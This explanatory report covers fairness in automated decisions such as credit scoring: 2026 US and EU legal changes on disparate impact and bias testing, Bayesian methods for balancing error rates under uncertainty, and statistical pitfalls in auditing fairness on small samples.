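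In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule also bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to groups with particular needs. According to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, this practically ends such programs at for-profit lenders.

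The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Opponents have sued in the District of Columbia to have it vacated. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

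HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The law firm Nixon Peabody therefore advises in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that landlords and lenders still have to consider the effects of their policies even if HUD withdraws the regulations.

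In employment, the statute still provides for disparate-impact claims, but the federal government is less likely to bring them. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026) describes how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's enforcement plan of June 4, 2026 puts disparate-treatment claims first. The Justice Department has gone further and called the commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. It argues in part, according to HR Dive, that fear of liability may push employers to make decisions based on race.

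The change matters most for programs that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to discriminate by race, color or national origin, but only agency regulations extended the ban to unintended effects. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations, so the regulations have little effect unless agencies enforce them. The Justice Department rescinded its regulations on unintended effects in December 2025, without public comment, according to Harvard EELP, a Harvard law program. The Education Department followed on July 23, 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In September, a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing some of these requirements against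 Louisiana entities, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*.

None of this stops a bank or employer from measuring its error rates, but it weakens one reason to do so. One remaining reason is that unequal effects can still be evidence of intentional discrimination, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*. Another is that states can enforce the law themselves. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending, employment and healthcare, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

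### What European law allows

In the European Union, data protection law is the first obstacle to testing. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organizations from processing data about people's ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

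The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only the providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organizations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its credit scores from another company can now rely on the exception to test them itself.

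The exception applies only when using sensitive data is "strictly necessary", and the organization must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough;
- technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
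- the organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which widened the exception, justifies the change in a recital that calls bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest". Article 9 of the GDPR allows sensitive data to be used for such an interest when a law provides for it. European data protection authorities had supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply. But in an opinion summarized by Mondaq, they warned that the changes must not weaken fundamental rights, and listed the use of sensitive data among their main concerns.

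Article 4a permits testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias in their data, but the same regulation postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duty now begins on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself was still in the legislative process on July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

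The conditions in Article 4a fit retraining a model much better than they fit group-specific cut-offs, although the word "correction" could seem to permit such cut-offs. A bank can delete its ethnicity data after retraining, but to apply different cut-offs it would need the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it used the rule.

Equality law is a bigger obstacle to using the attribute in decisions. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids treating anyone less favorably because of racial or ethnic origin, in employment and in access to goods and services. It lets member states take positive action to make up for disadvantages, but a bank that set a different cut-off for each ethnic group could not easily rely on that provision. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics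 supported the difference. Insurers have had to ignore sex in new contracts since December 2012, even though men and women differ in life expectancy and in how often they crash their cars.

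## Balance when the probabilities are uncertain

Whether a rule is balanced depends on the true probabilities that link features, outcomes and groups, and a bank can only estimate these from past applicants. The examples so far treated 200 applicants as the whole population. Suppose instead that they are a random sample from a much larger population in which the bank's rule approves exactly 80% of the people who would repay in each group. The sample contains only 60 people who would repay from one group and 30 from the other, so the measured true positive rates would differ by about 7 percentage points on average, even if every recorded outcome is correct.

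Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that nobody can guarantee or verify exact balance from a finite sample. Equal rates in the sample do not prove equal rates in the population, and may be impossible to achieve. If a sample has two repayers from one group and three from the other, their approval rates can match only at 0% or 100%. Research on balancing decisions has often ignored this problem. For example, *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) ignores the error from estimating probabilities and calls this common practice.

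### A belief over several models

Dimitrakakis and colleagues account for this uncertainty when choosing a decision rule. A model θ is a complete set of probabilities for features, outcomes and groups. The decision maker's belief, β, assigns a probability to each model, given the data and some starting assumptions. Suppose a bank has seen only two applicants with certain features, and both repaid. A simple estimate would put their repayment rate at 100%. In most of their experiments, Dimitrakakis and colleagues start every count at one half. Here that would give an average estimate of 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, and β would still give considerable probability to lower rates. After 200 repayments out of 200, β would give very little probability to rates well below 100%.

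The decision maker then looks for the rule π that maximizes

(1 − λ) × expected utility − λ × expected unfairness

Utility is what the decision maker gains from a decision given the outcome, for example 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. As in the penalty used in training, λ is the weight on fairness, and the framework leaves its choice to the decision maker. Unfairness is the deviation from the linear condition for balance, calculated under each model and then averaged:

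f(π) = Σ_θ β(θ) Σ_{a,y,z} | Σₓ π(a|x) Δ_θ(x, y, z) |^p

If the models form a continuous range, the outer sum becomes an integral. A rule has Bayesian balance at level α if f(π) is at most α^p.

A simpler approach is to average the models first and treat the average as the true model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call balance under this average model marginal balance. Averaging first doesn't change expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities. However, it can understate unfairness, because a gap that favors one group in some models can cancel a gap that favors the other group in the rest.

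### Three models of the same applicants

An example shows why Dimitrakakis and colleagues penalize expected deviation instead of requiring exact balance under every model. Consider only the people who would repay. Half belong to each group, and a quarter fall in each of four credit bands. The bank has three models, which agree on these facts but not on how each group's repayers are spread over the bands. For each band, take the share of all repayers minus the share of the first group's repayers:

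- model 1: ε(1, −1, −1, 1)
- model 2: ε(−1, 1, −1, 1)
- model 3: ε(1, 1, −1, −1)

The paper gives the first three numbers for each model, and the fourth follows because the four must add up to zero. If ε is 5 percentage points, model 1 puts 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the first group's repayers in the four bands, and 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the second group's.

Suppose the bank approves half of the applicants in bands 1 and 2 and everyone in bands 3 and 4. Multiplying these approval rates by the differences and adding the results gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1 + 1 = 0 for model 1 and −1/2 + 1/2 − 1 + 1 = 0 for model 2, so the rule is balanced for repayers under both. For model 3 the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the rule is not balanced, and the true positive rates are 80% and 70%.

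Each model alone permits non-trivial balanced rules, but the only rules balanced under all three give every band the same chance of approval. Adding the conditions for models 1 and 2 shows that bands 3 and 4 must have equal chances. The condition for model 1 then implies that bands 1 and 2 have equal chances, and the condition for model 3 makes all four equal.

A bank that required exact balance under every model would have to ignore its applicants' features even if model 3 had only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. This is the usual situation, because the kind of belief used in most of the experiments gives every range of models some probability. Only trivial rules are exactly balanced under all of them. If the bank instead penalizes the expected deviation from balance, it can accept a large gap under an improbable model or a small gap under a probable one.

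The same models show how marginal balance can go wrong. Suppose the three models are equally likely. The table compares the rule above with one that approves everyone in bands 1 and 4, nobody in band 2 and two thirds of band 3. Each cell gives the true positive rate of the first group, then that of the second.

| | Approve ½, ½, 1, 1 | Approve 1, 0, ⅔, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% / 75% | 60% / 73.3% |
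| Model 2 | 75% / 75% | 70% / 63.3% |
| Model 3 | 80% / 70% | 70% / 63.3% |
| Average model | 76.7% / 73.3% | 66.7% / 66.7% |
| Average size of the gap | 3.3 points | 8.9 points |

The rule in the last column is perfectly balanced under the average model but unbalanced under every model that might be true. The other rule looks worse under the average model but has a much smaller expected gap.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) found a similar effect in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, which studies a weak form of demographic parity instead of balance. They tuned models so that the best single estimate of unfairness exactly met a target. Given the remaining uncertainty, the true unfairness was more likely than not to exceed the target, and in some simulations it had a real chance of exceeding it by half. On data about 5,855 COMPAS defendants, they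 could not reliably distinguish a model tuned to a target of 0.2 from one tuned to 0.5.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues say informally that a less certain decision maker will decide more randomly. More exactly, the decision maker will rely less on people's features. A lottery is one way to do this, but so is approving everyone.

### From the belief to the true model

A rule that is nearly balanced under the belief may not be balanced in reality. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a bound on the difference for p = 1. They call a belief (ε, δ)-accurate if it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to models in which every P(x | y, z) and P(x | y) is within ε of its true value. If a rule's Bayesian or marginal deviation is at most α, the theorem says that its deviation under the true model is at most

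α + 2 · |A| · |Z| · |Y| · (ε + δ)

Here α is the imbalance the decision maker already expects, ε allows for small errors in the models close to the truth, and δ allows for the belief's weight on models far from the truth. The numbers of decisions |A|, groups |Z| and outcomes |Y| appear because the measure adds up deviations over all their combinations.

The bound is loose. For a bank with two of each, every percentage point of ε or δ adds 0.16 to it. For comparison, approving only band 1 in the earlier example left a 10-point gap in true positive rates, and its deviation was just 0.089. With the 12 groups in the COMPAS experiment, each point adds 0.96, about half the largest deviation any rule can have.

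As stated, the bound can also fail when there are many feature values, because small errors add up. Suppose a bank believes that each group's repayers are spread evenly over 100 feature values, with 1% at each. In fact, the first group's repayers are spread evenly over the first 50 values, with 2% at each, and the second group's over the other 50. No probability is off by more than one percentage point. If the bank approves everyone with one of the first 50 values, it expects equal true positive rates, but the actual rates are 100% and 0%. The deviation is 1, while the theorem allows at most 0.16. The argument works if ε limits the total error over all feature values and the belief has the right group shares for each outcome.

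The bound is the same for Bayesian and marginal balance, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It does suggest that the choice matters most when data are scarce, since both deviations approach the true deviation as the belief becomes accurate.

### Finding the rules and comparing them

To find a good rule, Dimitrakakis and colleagues draw 16 models at random from the belief. For each one, the program calculates how the objective would change if it slightly raised or lowered each chance π(a|x), and it moves the chances in the direction that improves the objective. It repeats this many times. To keep the chances between 0 and 1, the program can adjust unrestricted numbers w instead and set

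π(a|x) = e^{w(a,x)} / Σ_{a′} e^{w(a′,x)}

They found that 16 models were enough for stable results. For marginal balance, the program takes similar steps but uses only the average model.

The first experiment used artificial data with eight feature values, two groups, two outcomes and two decisions. Each of 10 runs used randomly chosen true probabilities and 100 generated observations. The decision maker started with eight equally likely models, one of which was true. The Bayesian rule's advantage grew with λ. In some cases, the marginal rule at first got worse as data arrived, and caught up only once the data had nearly identified the true model. At similar levels of utility, the Bayesian rule violated balance less. This was a favorable test, though, because a real bank cannot count on having the true model among a short list of candidates.

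The second experiment used the first 6,000 COMPAS records for training and the remaining 1,214 for evaluation. The rule used six features about age and earlier convictions to predict reoffending within two years. When λ was zero, so that fairness had no weight, the Bayesian and marginal rules did equally well, as expected, because utility is linear. The Bayesian rule did better whenever fairness had some weight.

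The held-out set is small for measuring balance. It averages about 51 records for each combination of the 12 groups and two outcomes, and has far fewer for rare groups. Dimitrakakis and colleagues warn that measured performance may not improve steadily with more training data, and that even a rule based on the true model would look imperfect on such a sample. The experiment also used only one split of the data, and the data included the reoffenders whom ProPublica should have removed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the Bayesian rule beats the marginal one than of how balanced either rule would be in practice.

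### When decisions determine what one learns

In the third experiment, the court saw a defendant's outcome and group only if it released the defendant, so its decisions determined what data it would have later. The Bayesian rule remained robust, while the marginal rule's performance declined. The Bayesian rule now did better than the marginal rule even with λ at zero.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues presume that taking account of uncertainty made the Bayesian rule more robust. But with λ at zero, the two methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from how they search for a rule. One possible explanation is that drawing 16 models at random makes the Bayesian rule vary from step to step, so the court releases some people it would otherwise have detained and learns from the results. If the method drew only one model, it would approximate Thompson sampling, a technique for exploring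 in this way.

Ideally, a decision maker would plan for what each decision could teach it. If V(β) is the best total it can expect from now on with belief β, then

V(β_t) = max over π of [(1 − λ)U_t − λF_t + expected V(β_{t+1})]

where U_t and F_t are the current step's utility and unfairness. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Dimitrakakis and colleagues optimize only the current step, and accept that this is not the best policy in the long run. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It has few records for one group and estimates their chance at 45%, though it is really 60%. A short-sighted bank that cares only about profit refuses them all and never discovers its mistake, but a far-sighted one would make some loans to find out.

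Learning over time can upset balance even when a bank starts with balanced rules and sees every outcome. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (2018) proves that no algorithm that chooses among several balanced predictors as people arrive can always stay balanced and also do about as well as the best single predictor in hindsight. The order of arrivals is part of the reason. Suppose a bank begins with a rule that approves 60% of repayers in both groups, then switches to one that approves 80%. If 80 of the first group's 100 repayers apply before the switch and only 20 of the second group's 100 do, the overall true positive rates are 64% and 76%. The paper also shows that an algorithm can avoid this conflict under a weaker criterion, equal overall error rates, if it learns separately for each group.

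### Testing error rates on a sample

An auditor who cannot verify exact balance can still test for a gap large enough to matter. Woodworth and colleagues take the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and flag a rule if this figure exceeds α/2 in the sample. The test clears a balanced rule and flags any rule with a true gap of at least α, each with probability above 1 − δ, if the sample size is more than

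16 · log(32/δ) / (α² · m)

where m is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the bank's case, the rarest combination is repayers in the second group, who make up 15% of applicants. To detect a 10-point gap with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 69,000 applicants. It is cautious because it has to cover every possible rule. An ordinary calculation of sampling error suggests that about 2,500 would be enough to compare the bank's true positive rates, which is still far more than 200.

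Audits often have much less data than this. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines several audits, one of which compares true positive rates by race among hospital patients with diabetes. Two of the groups had only 43 and 31 readmissions. If a model caught half of the readmissions in each group, the margin of error for the gap between their true positive rates would be about 23 percentage points either way. The paper also reports what happened when computers carried out the same models' arithmetic differently. The change reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts for which the range of plausible gaps included the pass mark of 0.05, and none of the 43 for which it did not.

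Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use a standard large-sample test if every combination of group and decision has at least 30 people, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. They designed the method for demographic parity and extended it to equal opportunity. It also shows when a group is too small to test. For example, if a rule refuses 90% of all applicants, a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members before the result is statistically significant. Tests of balance need even larger groups, because each comparison includes only the people with one outcome. A test that finds no violation in a small group is therefore weak evidence of balance, and an institution should not get credit for passing it.

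Reporting the size of a gap without its direction introduces another error, because chance differences in either direction then count as gaps. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which two groups have the same true rate of 50%, and the auditor sees 500 people from one and 2,000 from the other. The measured gap averages 2 percentage points although the true gap is zero. If an institution then compares an old model that has no gap with a new one that has a 5-point gap, the audit will on average show an increase of only 3 points. Averaging ten such audits makes the result look more precise but doesn't correct the error.

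Margins of error can mislead too. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, two common methods gave intervals of the same width that should have contained the true change 95% of the time. One method's intervals did so 92% of the time and the other's 85%. The less reliable method reached firm conclusions more often, classifying the change correctly in 376 of 2,000 audits and wrongly in 43, compared with 78 and 3 for the other method.

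An auditor who tests a balanced rule every month at the 5% level will eventually find a violation by chance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a test that avoids this problem. The auditor places imaginary bets that the next observations will show a difference between the groups. If there is no difference, the auditor cannot expect to profit, and the chance that the starting stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and report a violation once the stake has grown 20-fold.

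When outcomes take a lot of work to determine, data on people without a recorded outcome can still help an audit. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes. Doctors had determined whether the patient had depression in only 872 cases, and another 28,766 patients had no label. Gao and Gronsbell used the labeled patients to estimate each unlabeled patient's chance of depression from the model's score and facts such as age and sex, and included these estimates in the error rates. This cut the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5%. They found no statistically significant difference between white and other patients. The method assumes that the labeled patients are a random sample, so it does not solve the problem of a bank that sees repayment only for approved applicants.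 In simulations with only 100 labeled people, its intervals were too narrow, as were those of the other methods.

### Building a rule from limited data

Some methods account for sampling error when setting the decision rule. *FaiREE* (2022) sets cut-offs for an existing score so that, with a chosen probability, both error-rate gaps stay within a tolerance. The guarantee holds for finite samples and for any distribution of the data.

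Limited data also weaken the case for balancing a finished model. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the best possible score gives the best balanced rule, but a bank cannot learn that score exactly from a finite sample. Woodworth and colleagues show that adjusting other models can fail badly. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. The first group includes 95% of those who would repay and 5% of those who would not. In both groups, 90% of the people who would repay have a long credit history, as do 10% of the others. The most accurate yes-or-no model approves everyone in the first group and ignores credit history, because group membership is the better predictor. An adjustment that sees only the model's recommendation and the applicant's group cannot produce a balanced rule that is more accurate than approving everyone, which is wrong half the time. Approving everyone with a long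 credit history would be balanced and wrong only 10% of the time.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training a nearly balanced model on part of the data and using the rest to correct the remaining imbalance.

### When base rates change

Estimates from past applicants can also go out of date. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, published in February, prove that balance survives the kind of change that Parikh and colleagues simulated, in which base rates change but the features keep the same distribution among people with the same outcome and group. Each group's error rates come from

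P(a | y, z) = Σₓ π(a|x) P(x | y, z)

and nothing on the right has changed, so a balanced rule stays balanced. An unbalanced rule also keeps exactly the same gaps.

If the second group's base rate rose from 30% to 50% in this way, the bank would still approve 80% of its repayers and 20% of its defaulters. But the group's selection rate would rise from 38% to 50%, and the share of its approved applicants who repay would rise from 63% to 80%. Demographic parity and predictive parity are therefore less stable than balance. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a rule can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if either its decisions carry no information about the outcome or the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other.

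In the simulations, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 as base rates changed, while the gap in selection rates ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. The simulated data satisfied the assumption by design, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how often real changes satisfy it.

The assumption can fail when the features cause the outcome. Suppose half of each group is wealthy, and 80% of wealthy applicants and 20% of the others would repay. A bank that approves only wealthy applicants has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Then a recession leaves 20 of every 100 applicants in the second group wealthy, but doesn't change the chance of repayment at each level of wealth. Of the 32 who would now repay, 16 are wealthy, so the group's true positive rate falls to 50%. Its false positive rate falls to 6%.

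The rule is no longer balanced, but in both groups 80% of approved applicants still repay and 20% of refused applicants would. This kind of change preserves the reliability of the bank's decisions, whereas the kind that Asiaee and Aryan study preserves the bank's error rates. The bank may not be able to tell from new applications alone which kind has happened, since either can change the mix of features it sees. To find out, it needs repayment records from after the change.
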